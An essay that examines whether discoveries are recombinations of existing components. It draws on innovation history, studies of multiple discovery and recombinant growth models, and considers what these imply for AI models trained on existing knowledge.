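# Are discoveries recombinations of existing components? The evidence from innovation studies and what it implies for AI

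## What it means to say that discoveries are recombinations

The recombination view of innovation is that new ideas are mostly new arrangements of old ones. Economists and historians developed it in the first half of the twentieth century to explain machines and industries, and later researchers used it to measure novelty in patents, drugs and scientific papers. More recently it has become relevant to artificial intelligence, because large AI models learn from a great deal of existing writing. If discoveries are rearrangements of existing knowledge, these models would seem to contain the components of most future discoveries. Whether that follows depends on exactly what the view claims, and its supporters have meant several different things by it.

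### Where the idea comes from

Later writers take the phrase "new combinations" from the economist Joseph Schumpeter. In *The Theory of Economic Development* (1934, first published in German in 1911), he defined production as combining "materials and forces within our reach" and economic development as carrying out "new combinations". He listed five kinds: a new good, a new method of production, a new market, a new source of supply and a new way of organising an industry. These all concern business, and Schumpeter remarked that a new method of production need not rest on a new scientific discovery, which makes him an odd authority for a thesis about science. Researchers who measure novelty in scientific papers nonetheless trace their approach to his later work on business cycles, as *The geography of novel and atypical research* (Ke, Pan and Mao, 2025) does in its review of that literature.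 Schumpeter also insisted that new combinations come in jumps, and wrote that adding mail coaches, however many, will not produce a railway.

The sociologist S. C. Gilfillan, who studied ships, held that important inventions evolve "by petty accretions, not by sudden and heroic creation" (quoted in Ballandonne, 2017, *On Geniuses and Heroes*). The economic historian Abbott Payson Usher gave insight a larger role. In *Technical Change and Capital Formation* (1955), he described invention as a cumulative synthesis, in which a series of insights brings together many items that began independently. One of his examples is the air pump. Torricelli and Pascal worked out the principles of air pressure, Otto von Guericke then built a pump that could produce a real vacuum, and his work mattered for Newcomen's steam engine and Boyle's experiments on gases.

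The fullest modern version is *The structure of invention* (2007), by W. Brian Arthur, an economist at the Santa Fe Institute. In his account, an inventor links a need to a natural effect that could meet it, then has to make the link work in practice. That raises problems whose solutions raise further problems, until each one can be solved with existing parts. Arthur concludes that "to invent something is to find it in what previously exists". His examples include Gary Starkweather, the inventor of the laser printer, who saw early on that a laser could paint an image onto a copier drum. The laser was too heavy to swing back and forth thousands of times a second, so Starkweather kept it still and moved the beam with a spinning mirror of many facets. The facets then had to line up more exactly than anyone could afford to machine them, so he added a lens that corrected the error.

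### Components, old and new

In *Invention as a combinatorial process*, Youn, Strumsky and colleagues (2015) list what goes into an incandescent light bulb: electricity, a heated filament, an inert gas and a glass bulb. Each is a *component*, meaning a unit that an analyst counts as part of a discovery or invention. If all four existed before anyone put them together, the light bulb is a *recombination*, meaning a new combination of existing components.

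Suppose instead that nobody had known of the gas and the inventor had to isolate it first. The gas would be a *new component*, a unit that first enters the record with this invention. The bulb would still be a new combination, but not a recombination. A later bulb with the same four components but a better-wound filament is a *refinement*, a new invention that reuses a combination already on record.

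The word "record" matters in these definitions because a thing can exist for years before any patent or paper mentions it. Youn and colleagues note that in the first decades of the nineteenth century almost every American patent seemed to introduce a new technology, partly because inventors were rushing to patent things that already existed.

A new component is also a poor guide to how deep a novelty goes. Arthur reserves the term "invention" for a technology that serves its purpose by a new principle. By that test James Watt's steam engine was only an improvement on Newcomen's, although it contained a new component, the separate condenser. The laser printer passes the test, although lasers and copier drums were both available already. (He grants that an improvement can matter more to the economy than an invention does, and Watt's engine is his example.)

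### Three claims that share a name

People who call discoveries recombinations may be making any of three claims.

- The *ancestry claim* is that every discovery draws on earlier things.
- The *counting claim* is that most discoveries contain no new component.
- The *sufficiency claim* is that one could find the valuable discoveries by searching combinations of what people already know.

The evidence for the ancestry claim comes from case histories, which support it almost without exception. Kary Mullis said of the polymerase chain reaction, the standard method for copying DNA, that every step in it had been done before. Even Wilhelm Roentgen, who discovered the previously unknown X-rays by accident in 1895, was working with equipment that physicists already used. Only an invention with no precursors would refute the claim, and such an invention is hard to imagine. The claim is therefore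 safe but rather uninformative, since it is equally true of discoveries whether or not they contain something new.

Testing the counting claim requires a tally from a dated record, using a fixed unit. Youn and colleagues tallied the codes that the US patent office uses to classify inventions, and found that new combinations of codes far outnumbered new codes. But a tally gives every item the same weight. If one discovery in a hundred introduced a new component, and those few gave rise to whole industries, the counting claim would be true but would badly mislead anyone who used it to find out where valuable discoveries come from. Youn and colleagues state that their research does not address the quality of the inventions.

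The sufficiency claim is much harder to establish. Its defenders have to show that recombinations account for most of the total value of discoveries, and that someone with only the older components could have picked out the good combinations in a feasible number of trials. The patent office has about 161,000 codes, which make some 13 billion pairs, not counting sets of three or more. The fact that a combination exists among so many doesn't show that anyone could have found it.

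Arthur comes close to accepting the ancestry claim while doubting the sufficiency claim. He writes that radically new technologies take more than access to building blocks. They also take a kind of craft, a sense of what will probably fail, which methods to use and whom to ask. He thinks this is why so many inventions in atomic physics came out of one place, the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge, in the first three decades of the twentieth century. *Does Technology Evolve?* (Arthur, 2009) also describes two processes that add to the stock of building blocks. Existing blocks combine into new ones, and occasionally a technology captures a newly discovered phenomenon, which then becomes a further block.

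### How finely to divide a discovery

Whether something counts as a recombination also depends on *granularity*, meaning how finely the analyst divides it into components. If the components are atoms, penicillin is a recombination, because its molecule consists of carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen, oxygen and sulphur, all of which chemists knew long before Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould was holding back his bacteria. By that standard, so is every other molecule made from known elements. If the components are whole substances, penicillin is a new one, because chemists hadn't known it before. An analyst can also choose an intermediate unit, the rings and chains from which chemists build molecules, and the answer then depends on whether chemists already knew the ones in penicillin. Only this last test depends on facts about penicillin, since the choice of unit alone settles the other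 two.

There is no natural level at which to divide a discovery into components. The parts of a technology are themselves technologies with their own parts, and Arthur says this nesting can go up to five or six layers deep. Researchers who study scientific papers have used very different units as components. Ke and colleagues list journals, chemicals, keywords, concepts taken from the text, and topics extracted by a statistical model. If the components are cited journals, a paper that announces a previously unknown particle may count as containing nothing new, since it can cite the same journals as every other paper in its field.

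Dividing components more finely makes the counting claim easier to satisfy and the sufficiency claim harder. More discoveries qualify as recombinations, but a list of the components is less help in finding them. Every molecule is a recombination of atoms, for example, but knowing only the periodic table does little to help a chemist find a drug. A list of known substances is far more useful, but penicillin was not on it before it was discovered. An argument from the counting claim to the sufficiency claim therefore has to use the same granularity throughout.

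### Boden's three kinds of creativity

The philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished three kinds of creativity, and her distinction often comes up in debates about machines. *Combinational* creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. *Exploratory* creativity finds what an existing space of ideas allows, as when a chemist makes the next member of a known family of compounds. *Transformational* creativity changes the space itself, so that ideas it had ruled out become possible.

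The difference between the first and third kinds is not the same as the difference between recombining existing components and adding new ones. Mathematicians created non-Euclidean geometry by giving up Euclid's postulate about parallel lines while keeping his points, lines and angles. This is a clear case of transformation, but a count of components would show little that was new, because it doesn't record changes to rules. Conversely, a newly isolated gas that replaces an older one in a light bulb is a new component, but it leaves the space of ideas about lighting much as it was.

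In *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation*, Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025) used Boden's scheme to classify methods for getting language models (AI systems that learn from text to produce text) to propose scientific ideas. They judged that the methods mostly stay at the combinational or exploratory level and called transformational creativity "still elusive". They based these classifications largely on how each method works and describe them as tendencies, so their judgment is better read as an informed expectation about the methods of that time than as a measured limit.

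### From recombination to trained models

A model's *training data* are the examples from which it learns. A language model is trained to predict what comes next in a piece of text, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. After training on a vast amount of text, the model retains much of what the text contains. Other models learn to predict a quantity. For example, one could train a model on records of the material, thickness, temperature and lifetime in hours of thousands of bulb filaments, and then use it to predict how long an untried filament would last.

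How reliable the model's prediction is for a new filament depends on how that filament compares with the ones in the training data. Training reduces the model's average error on those examples, so the model has been corrected many times where examples are plentiful. Where there are none, it still produces a number, but nothing has corrected it. A model trained only on carbon filaments may give a precise lifetime for a tungsten one and be wildly wrong. Such a case is *out-of-distribution*, meaning that it differs from the training examples in a way that makes the model's predictions unreliable.

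A new case can still be within a model's training distribution. Most long sentences that a language model processes are new to it, and it handles them because they resemble sentences in its training data. New combinations of old components are harder to classify as in or out of distribution. A filament material and a gas may each appear in thousands of training examples but never in the same bulb. The model's prediction for a bulb that combines them may well be accurate if they behave much as they did separately, but may be wrong if they react with each other.

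With these terms the argument from recombination to the reach of AI can be set out in steps:

1. Most valuable discoveries are recombinations, so their components were on record before anyone made the discovery.
2. The training data of AI models contain those components, along with many past combinations and how they turned out.
3. From such data a model can learn to predict how valuable an untried combination of recorded components would be.
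4. These predictions stay reliable for the combinations that would be valuable discoveries, because a new combination of familiar components is not out-of-distribution.
5. With reliable predictions to guide it, a search can pick out the valuable combinations at a cost that people can afford.
6. Therefore AI models trained on existing knowledge can reach most valuable discoveries.

None of these steps uses the ancestry claim. Premise 1 resembles the counting claim but is stronger, because it is about valuable discoveries, and a count of all discoveries could give the same result whether or not premise 1 were true. The sufficiency claim needs more than premise 1, and premises 3 to 5 supply the rest for the case where a trained model does the searching. Premise 2 depends partly on dates, because a model's training ends at some point and anything later has to reach it another way, such as by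 looking up recent papers. In the conclusion, "reach" has to mean finding the discoveries within a feasible number of trials, since a program that printed every possible combination in turn would eventually get to all of them but would be useless.

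## What histories of inventions show and what they cannot show

The first premise of that argument is that the components of most valuable discoveries were already on record. For a long time, the main support for it came from histories of famous inventions. Youn and colleagues remark that before their own count of patents, discussions of combination had relied largely on case studies. This section examines four of these cases in detail, with dates, because much depends on what the inventor could not get ready-made.

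### Four inventions taken apart

| Invention | Components already available | Made or measured for the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Printing press, about 1450 | Screw press (Roman times); goldsmiths' steel punches (long in use); paper (made in Germany from 1390); painters' oil-bound pigments (by the early 1400s) | Metal type of uniform height; ink that sticks to metal |
| Wright brothers' aircraft, 1903 | Light petrol engine (1885); curved wings on gliders (1890s); braced two-wing frame (1896) | Lift measurements; propellers; sideways balance; a lighter engine |
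| Polymerase chain reaction, 1983 | Enzyme that copies DNA (1956); separation of the strands by heat (1960); short synthetic DNA (laboriously by about 1970, by machine from about 1980) | Conditions for repeated cycles; later, a machine to run them |
| Jet engine, 1937 | Steam turbine (1884); centrifugal compressor (early 1900s) | Compact combustion chamber; blades that withstand the heat |

In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, the economist Charles Jones (2022) lists the components of Gutenberg's press as movable type, paper, ink, metallurgical advances and a wine press. Gutenberg could have bought the paper and the press. Printers in China had used ceramic type in the eleventh century and Korean printers had metal type by the fourteenth, but nobody has shown that Gutenberg knew of either. He needed thousands of letters of the same height that would lock together into a page, and an ink that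 would not run off them. Most of his work therefore went into what Jones calls "metallurgical advances". None of Gutenberg's type survives, and some historians doubt that he had the reusable metal mould that later printers used. Paper was available long before he printed, by about sixty years if we count from Germany's first paper mill and by some three centuries if we count from paper's arrival in Spain. There was no such gap for the type, because he developed it for his own printing.

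The Wright brothers had plenty of published work to draw on, but some of it was wrong. Their 1901 glider produced far less lift than they had calculated. They had used an eighteenth-century constant for air pressure that was about 50% too high. Other experimenters had published lower values, but the brothers could not tell from the literature alone which to believe. They built a small wind tunnel and tested well over a hundred model wings in it. They also designed propellers as rotating wings, had their mechanic build an engine because no manufacturer would supply one light enough, and learned to balance the machine by twisting its wings. Youn and colleagues note that their 1906 patent covers a method of control, not the aeroplane itself.

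By 1903, petrol engines of roughly the kind needed for powered flight had existed for eighteen years. Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had a government grant and a much better engine than the Wright brothers', with about fifty horsepower to their twelve, but his aircraft fell into the Potomac nine days before theirs flew.

The polymerase chain reaction comes closest to a pure recombination. Heat separates the two strands of a piece of DNA, short synthetic pieces called primers attach at either end of the stretch to be copied, and an enzyme builds new strands from there. Each repetition roughly doubles the number of copies. Kjell Kleppe and colleagues described copying with two primers in 1971, twelve years before Kary Mullis had the idea of repeating the cycle to multiply a chosen stretch. But primers were very laborious to make in 1971. If the machines that made them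 cheaply count as the last component, Mullis had his idea only two or three years after all the components were available.

Youn and colleagues list computer-controlled heating and cooling among the reaction's requirements. That is true of the mature method, but the first users moved tubes between water baths by hand and had to add fresh enzyme after every heating. Biochemists had described a heat-resistant enzyme from a hot-spring bacterium in 1976, and Mullis's company began to use it about ten years later.

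The order was reversed with the jet engine, where the idea came before a component it needed. Maxime Guillaume patented a turbojet in France in 1921, and Frank Whittle, who did not know of it, applied for his own patent in Britain in 1930. Neither man could have built a useful engine at the time. Whittle ran his first engine in 1937 and then spent years getting fuel to burn steadily in a small space in a fast stream of air. Metallurgists developed a suitable nickel alloy for the blades only around 1940, largely because people wanted the engine.

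The wait between the last component and the invention therefore depends on which component is counted as the last, and in a single case it can range from nothing to centuries. Whether the inventions count as recombinations also depends on how a component is defined. All four are recombinations if any wing or turbine counts as a component. But if a component has to perform well enough to work in the new machine, three of the four needed at least one that nobody had yet made.

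### Several inventors, one invention

A stronger argument for the power of available components comes from inventions that several people made independently, which sociologists call *multiples*. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 of them, collected from histories of the sciences, mathematics and mechanical invention. It includes calculus (Newton and Leibniz), natural selection (Darwin and Wallace) and the telephone (Bell and Gray). They left out some doubtful cases, such as the circulation of the blood, and put question marks against others. The jet engine is a later example. Hans von Ohain invented it independently of Whittle in the same decade, according to (Roughly) Daily (2025).

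The inference from such cases is reasonable, because when people working apart arrive at the same result, whatever they share is a better explanation than anything peculiar to one of them. Newton and Leibniz, for example, differed in many ways but had the mathematics of their time in common. Inventions made only once are weak evidence against this inference, because people have little reason to reinvent something once it is widely known.

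The sociologist Robert Merton (1963) stated the hypothesis carefully in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*. He wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and an appreciable number of investigators turn their attention to the problem. People who quote him tend to omit the second condition. He also rejected the idea that multiple discoveries make great scientists dispensable. In his account, other scientists would eventually make all of a genius's discoveries, but it would take a considerable number of them to do it.

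Merton had made a bolder claim two years earlier, in a paper that drew on 261 multiples by (Roughly) Daily's count. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his proposal that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples" and that the ones made only once need explaining. Many of Henry Cavendish's findings, for instance, were unknown to other scientists, who later made them again. The historian John Hedley Brooke describes another of Merton's arguments, that scientists worry so much about priority that single discoveries must often be multiples that somebody forestalled by making the discovery first. This is plausible for scientists who know that others are pursuing the same discovery. As a general law it is almost impossible to refute, because even a discovery made only once counts as a forestalled multiple.

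A list of multiples also doesn't show how common they are, because nobody made a matching list of discoveries made only once. *How common is independent discovery?*, by the economist Matt Clancy, collects attempts to measure the rate. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63% said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once, but only 1.2% said that this had already happened to their current project. Since people are on average about halfway through a project, Clancy estimates that it eventually happens to about 2.5% of projects. In structural biology, where researchers work out the shapes of large molecules such as proteins, Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein found a rate of 2.9%. For American patents, a count of formal disputes over who invented something first gives a rate of about 0.02%. This count surely misses people who dropped an invention without a dispute, but the true rate would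 have to be more than a hundred times higher to match the others.

Clancy then asks what would happen if the first discoverer gave up. With a 2 to 3% chance each year that someone else publishes the idea, the chance that nobody publishes it within twenty years is between 54% and 67%. At 10% a year, which he thinks possible for important ideas, it falls to 12%. These numbers assume a constant annual chance, which may well be false, but they still fit poorly with the view that a discovery is bound to follow soon after its components become available.

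### Other sources of coincidence

If important ideas are more often discovered more than once, this may be because more people are looking for them. Hill and Stein predicted how many citations the structure of each protein would bring, using only what scientists could have known before they started. Proteins with higher predicted citations attracted far more teams, and the most popular group of proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. The components and methods were much the same for all of them. Ernest Burgess argued in *The Function of Socialization in Social Evolution* (1916) that two possible inventions can have similar technical preconditions, yet one appears while the other never does. He attributed the difference to social demand and to whatever directs people's attention.

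Some evidence also comes from periods when scientists could not easily read one another's work. Both sides entered the First World War with the same scientific literature. Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger compared the titles of papers from each side, and Clancy reports that the titles grew less alike with each year of the war. If a common stock of components determined what scientists did next, one would expect more parallel work than that. However, titles are a rough guide to content, and the two sides may have had different wartime needs. After the Cold War ended, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis got help from a Soviet colleague with a problem that had stumped him for 20 years, in an area where Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work.

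Some inventions count as multiples mainly because they are defined broadly. In 1922, Ogburn and Thomas listed the incandescent light as claimed by a pair of inventors in 1838 and by another man in 1846. Clancy's list instead names Thomas Edison, Joseph Swan and Alexander Lodygin. All six worked on making a wire or filament glow, but only some of them made a usable lamp. Ogburn and Thomas also listed the flying machine under both Wright and Langley, although only the Wrights succeeded in flying with a pilot. A broader definition covers more inventors but gives less information about how to build the invention.

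Recent citation studies have a similar difficulty. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, searched more than 40 million journal articles for papers that displaced the same earlier work, meaning that later authors tended to cite the newer paper without the older one. They treated these papers as multiple discoveries, found many of them, and concluded that Merton was right. But two papers can displace a third while making different contributions. Li, Lin and Wu also found that these multiples are not independent of one another, and the original argument relied on independence. Citation measures can also miss real multiple discoveries. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) explains that if two papers report the same discovery and one cites the other, the usual index of disruption may miss both.

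Chance alone can also produce multiples. Suppose that a thousand discoveries are within reach and that researchers make a thousand successful attempts, each landing on one of the discoveries at random. The number of times a given discovery is made then very nearly follows a Poisson distribution. The probability that it is made exactly *k* times is e^(−μ)μ^k/*k*!, where μ is the average number of times each discovery is made, in this case 1. About 368 of the discoveries are never made, 368 are made once, 184 twice, and 80 three or more times. That gives 264 multiples, even though every discovery was equally likely to be made and more than a third remain unmade.

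The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2010) argues that if inventions are inevitable, their inventors should be interchangeable, almost random. He says that the psychologist Dean Simonton found exactly this when he went back to the 1922 list. But the chance model also predicts interchangeable inventors.

A model with equal odds is too simple. Li and colleagues found a long tail instead of the Poisson pattern, with a few discoveries that had very many discoverers. Uneven attention would help to explain the tail, and it would also weaken the inference from multiples. If the same thousand attempts were spread so that a hundred popular discoveries drew 5.5 each on average and the other nine hundred drew 0.5, about 97 of the popular hundred would be made more than once, while about 546 of the thousand would not be made at all. A historian who studied only those 97 would think discovery inevitable.

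### Hindsight and the missing failures

The case histories have a more basic weakness, which is that taking an invention apart afterwards always works. Anything that functions has parts, and for nearly any part a determined historian can find a precursor. Even the Wrights' sideways balance has one. Matthew Boulton patented hinged surfaces for the purpose in Britain in 1868, and the patent lay forgotten until after aeroplanes were flying. When a part has no precursor, one can divide it further or describe it more loosely, as with "metallurgical advances". A method that would return the same verdict on every invention cannot be evidence that the verdict is true. (Discoveries that began with a new observation, such as X-rays, are the harder cases for it.)

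Historians also choose inventions that succeeded. Their histories can show how often the components of a successful invention already existed, but the sufficiency claim depends on how often people succeed when the components exist. Suppose a hundred famous inventions were all made from parts already on hand. Their histories would be the same whether inventors had tried two hundred combinations of such parts, and half had worked, or a hundred thousand, and one in a thousand had worked.

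Failed combinations rarely leave much of a record, and they may be the majority. Jones repeats a question that the economist George Akerlof is said to have asked in a seminar, whether most of the possible combinations weren't "like chicken ice cream". Langley's failure is on record because he was famous and had public money, and because his aircraft crashed in front of reporters. Merton described the same gap in the study of multiples, writing that we usually know which scientists made a discovery but not how many others worked on the problem without solving it. We therefore don't know how many it takes to make a solution likely.

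A fair historical test would have to choose problems without regard to whether they were later solved. Researchers could take the problems that engineers or scientists named as important in some past year and have people who don't know the answers list the components available at that date. These people would use only documents from the time and a fixed rule for what counts as one component. A component would count as available only once it performed well enough for the job. The petrol engine of 1885, for example, would not count for an aeroplane that needed a lighter one. The researchers would also need a record of who tried and gave up, and they would have to define "the same invention" in advance. They could then test whether the arrival of the last component predicts a solution better than the number of people working on the problem does.

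Hill and Stein's study comes closest to this among those Clancy reviews. Structural biologists normally deposit each finished model in the Protein Data Bank, a shared archive that keeps most submissions confidential until publication, so it contains work by rival teams even when one loses the race to publish first. But it too omits teams that gave up before finishing a model.

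## Growth models in which new ideas are combinations of old ones

Histories of invention leave out how many combinations people tried without success, so economists who build growth models (equations for how an economy's output changes over time) have to assume a rule for how often combinations succeed. They also assume that new ideas are combinations of old ones, so their models are not evidence for that claim. The models can show what would follow if the claim were true, but the results depend heavily on the economists' other assumptions.

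### Romer's count

The economist Paul Romer argued that a great deal remains to be discovered because so many combinations are possible. In a PBS interview, he gave the example of bronze, a mixture of copper and tin that is much stronger than either. In an article for Econlib, an online economics library, he counted the possible mixtures of four elements. There are about a hundred elements, so he put the number of ways to choose four at 100 × 99 × 98 × 97, or about 94 million. He then let the proportions be whole numbers from 1 to 10, with the smallest always 1, which gives about 3,500 sets of proportions for each choice and 330 billion recipes in all.

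This figure is 24 times too high because Romer counts each set of four elements once for each of its 24 possible orders. The correct number is about 13.5 billion, which barely weakens his point, since a laboratory that tested a thousand recipes a day would still need about 37,000 years to try them all.

Romer also observed, as Jones reports, that the ingredients of a children's chemistry set can form more combinations than there are atoms in the universe. If each ingredient is either in the mixture or out of it, the set needs 266 ingredients to match the usual estimate of 10^80 atoms. If the order of mixing also matters, 60 ingredients are enough.

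None of these counts measures how many mixtures are worth having, because each would be the same whether one mixture in ten or one in ten billion were valuable.

### Weitzman's pairs

Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, built a model of economic growth on the number of possible combinations of ideas. His analogy was an agricultural research station that develops new plant varieties by crossing existing ones. In the simplest version of the model, researchers combine existing ideas two at a time and test whether each pair makes a useful new idea.

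A stock of *A* useful ideas contains *A*(*A* − 1)/2 possible pairs, and researchers test each pair only once. If the stock rises from 8 to 10 ideas, the number of pairs rises from 28 to 45. The 17 extra pairs, each of which includes at least one new idea, are the untested ones. If *H* is the number of untested pairs and a share π of them succeed, the stock grows by π*H*, and researchers can then pair each success with all the other ideas.

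The essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* works through this process starting with 100 ideas and assuming that 1% of pairs produce a new idea. The first 4,950 pairs yield 49 new ideas. The next round has 6,076 untested pairs and yields 61. Growth looks unremarkable for a while, but after five rounds there are more than 1.6 million pairs to test, and one round later more than 150 million.

Explosive growth is not guaranteed, however. Each new idea can be paired with roughly *A* existing ideas, and about π*A* of those pairs succeed. With 100 ideas and a success rate of 1%, each new idea therefore leads to about one more, and to more than one as the stock grows. With a success rate of 0.1%, each leads to only about 0.1 more. Testing all pairs of the original 100 ideas then yields about five new ones, and the next round yields half an idea on average, so growth stops at about 105 ideas.

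Weitzman did not leave the success rate fixed. He assumed that it depends on how much researchers spend on each pair. If they spend *J* in total, each untested pair gets *J*/*H*, and the number of new ideas is

*H* × π(*J*/*H*).

The success rate is zero when spending is zero and rises with spending, but each additional dollar raises it by less than the one before. For example, suppose that π = *x*/(*x* + 100), where *x* is the spending on each pair in thousands of dollars, and that the research budget is $10 million.

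| Untested pairs | Spending per pair | Success rate | New ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | $588,000 | 85% | 14.5 |
| 1,000 | $10,000 | 9.1% | 90.9 |
| 100,000 | $100 | 0.1% | 99.9 |

This budget never produces more than 100 new ideas, however many pairs there are. When spending per pair is very small, the success rate is nearly proportional to it, so π(*J*/*H*) is close to π′(0) × *J*/*H*, where π′(0) is the effect of the first dollar. The number of new ideas is *H* times the success rate, so *H* cancels out and the total is about π′(0) × *J*. In the last row of the table, doubling the budget would almost exactly double the number of new ideas, but doubling the number of pairs would add less than a tenth of an idea.

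From this, Weitzman drew his main conclusion, that growth is limited less by people's ability to generate new ideas than by their ability to process them into usable form. Growth settles at a steady rate if a country spends a constant share of its income on research and its income grows along with its ideas and its capital. The essay gives rough numbers for the change from one regime to the other. If a test cost $1 million, the entire US economy of 2020 could pay for 21 million tests a year, enough to test the 1.6 million pairs in the sixth round but not the 150 million in the seventh.

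Some of this depends on two assumptions. *On the Transition Dynamics in Endogenous Recombinant Growth Models* (Privileggi, 2010) states that the effect of the first dollar must be finite. If the success rate instead rose with the square root of spending per pair, the number of new ideas would be proportional to the square root of *J* × *H*, and extra pairs would always help. The model also treats all untested pairs as equally promising. If researchers could tell in advance which pairs were better, a larger supply would help them even on a fixed budget, because they could choose from more.

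In Weitzman's model, growth can stop if ideas become harder to combine and can become infinite if they become easier to combine. *Endogenous Recombinant Growth* (Tsur and Zemel, 2006) lets the economy choose its research spending instead of fixing the share in advance. In that version, growth continues only if the long-run return on investment exceeds people's impatience to consume. Even then, two economies with the same stock of ideas can have different outcomes, because research may never be worth paying for in one that starts with too little capital.

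### Jones's recipes

In Weitzman's model, an idea either works or does not. But the light bulb helped people much more by improving on the candle than by adding a second source of light. In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Jones therefore assigns each combination a productivity level and assumes that the economy uses the most productive one found so far.

If there are *N* ingredients and each is either in a recipe or out of it, there are 2^*N* recipes. In the simplest case, each recipe's productivity is an independent random draw from an exponential distribution, in which the chance of exceeding *x* times the mean is e^(−*x*). Among *n* recipes, the expected number that exceed *x* times the mean is then *n*e^(−*x*). This falls to one when *x* = ln *n*, so the best recipe should be near ln *n* times the mean. Its exact expected value is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n* times the mean, and that sum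 is very close to ln *n* + 0.577.

With ten ingredients there are 1,024 recipes, and the expected best is about 7.5 times the mean. With twenty there are 1,048,576, and the expected best is about 14.4 times the mean. Multiplying the number of recipes by a thousand therefore only about doubles the expected best. Since ln(2^*N*) is *N* × ln 2, or about 0.69*N*, each extra ingredient improves the best recipe by the same amount, so the best recipe grows in proportion to the number of ingredients. If the number of ingredients grows by 2% a year, productivity also grows by 2% a year in the long run.

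The number of ingredients has to grow exponentially. If instead the number of recipes grew by 2% a year, the best recipe would improve by the same small amount every year, so its percentage growth would fall toward zero. With 100 ingredients, 2% growth in ingredients means two more a year, which multiplies the number of recipes by four. With 200 ingredients, it means four more, which multiplies the number by sixteen.

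Researchers add the ingredients, and the number of researchers grows with the population. In the simplest version, each researcher adds a fixed number of ingredients a year. Growth then depends on having ever more researchers, and if the population stopped growing, the growth rate of productivity would slowly fall towards zero. Jones counts only the ingredients whose recipes researchers have evaluated, not all the ingredients that exist. An addition might be an old material that nobody had considered before, an earlier recipe that now serves as an ingredient, or a newly discovered substance. The equations are the same in each case, so the model does not distinguish recombinations from new components.

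The result holds for some distributions besides the exponential. If productivities follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), steady growth continues at half the rate. If their logarithms follow a normal distribution, very good recipes are common enough for growth to accelerate without limit. The Gompertz distribution, which demographers use for human lifespans, has so few very high values that productivity improves by only a fixed amount each year, even when every new ingredient doubles the number of recipes.

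### Kortum's heavy tail

Samuel Kortum's model in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997) had produced steady growth without combining ideas. He assumed that ideas are draws from a distribution with a *Pareto tail*, in which the chance of exceeding *x* is proportional to *x*^(−β) for large *x*. This is a *heavy tail*, meaning that a few items can hold a large share of the total. If β is 2 and the smallest possible value is 1, one draw in 10,000 exceeds 100. In an exponential distribution, only about one draw in 22,000 exceeds ten times the mean.

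Among *n* draws, the expected number above *x* is *n* × *x*^(−β). This falls to one when *x* = *n*^(1/β), which is roughly the size of the best draw. If β is 2, four times as many draws make the best one about twice as good. If each researcher makes one draw a year and the number of researchers grows by 4% a year, the number of draws also grows by 4% a year, and productivity grows by 2% a year.

Growth explodes if the quality of ideas has a Pareto tail, as in Kortum's model, and every combination of *N* ingredients is a possible recipe, as in Jones's. The best of 2^*N* draws is about 2^(*N*/β), where β is the Pareto exponent, so with β at 2, every two extra ingredients double the quality of the best recipe.

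| Ingredients | Recipes | Best recipe, exponential (mean = 1) | Best recipe, Pareto with β = 2 (minimum = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 7.5 | about 32 |
| 20 | about 1.05 million | 14.4 | about 1,000 |
| 30 | about 1.07 billion | 21.4 | about 33,000 |

With 100 ingredients growing by 2% a year, productivity would double every year. With 200, it would quadruple. No economy has ever grown like that, so a model with steady growth cannot have both exponentially growing ingredients and a Pareto tail. Daron Acemoglu and Pablo Azar, whose work inspired Jones, kept the Pareto tail but added only one new good in each period, so the number of possible recipes doubles each period and growth is steady.

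Jones tried to decide between his model and Kortum's by counting patents. Whatever the distribution, the chance that the next draw beats the best of *K* earlier ones is about 1/*K*, because each draw is equally likely to be the best. The number of record-breaking ideas a year is therefore the yearly growth rate of *K*. In Kortum's model that rate is constant, which fitted the American data Kortum had, in which domestic inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985. In Jones's model the rate rises with the number of researchers. By 2019, American inventors were receiving 186,000 patents a year, and the total including foreign inventors was 390,000.

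Jones grants that changes in the law may account for part of that rise. He therefore also used a count of "breakthrough" patents, which other researchers had identified from the patents' text. That count grew more than twentyfold over the twentieth century but was fairly stable between 1950 and 1980. Even a perfect count would test only how large new ideas are compared with old ones. If the distribution of idea sizes had a thin tail, we would expect a rising number of small improvements whether or not the ideas were combinations.

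The thin tail also implies that differences in productivity between products, and the gap between the best recipe and the second best, should shrink over time relative to productivity itself. Jones acknowledges that this does not match the facts and that his model needs a separate explanation for them. Heavy tails in economic data do not rule out a thin tail for recipes, though measured patent values are heavily skewed. In an earlier version of the paper, Jones pointed out that steady growth can itself produce the Pareto distributions that economists find in firm sizes and incomes.

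### Who sorts the recipes

In Jones's model, researchers learn the productivity of every recipe that their ingredients can make. This is physically impossible with a few hundred ingredients. Jones responds that only good ideas take time to evaluate, because people can dismiss bad ones, such as chicken ice cream, at once. He compares researchers to chess grandmasters, who often find the move that a computer chooses after searching billions of positions. He also quotes the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who wrote that "the sterile combinations do not even present themselves to the mind of the inventor".

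The model does not produce steady growth without this answer. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* illustrates why with an example in which the productivity of new combinations follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. If current productivity is zero, one new combination in two is an improvement. If it is 1, about one in six is. If it is 5, researchers have to try more than 3 million combinations, on average, to find a better one. If each of those cost something, research budgets that grew at a steady percentage rate could not keep up, and growth would slow.

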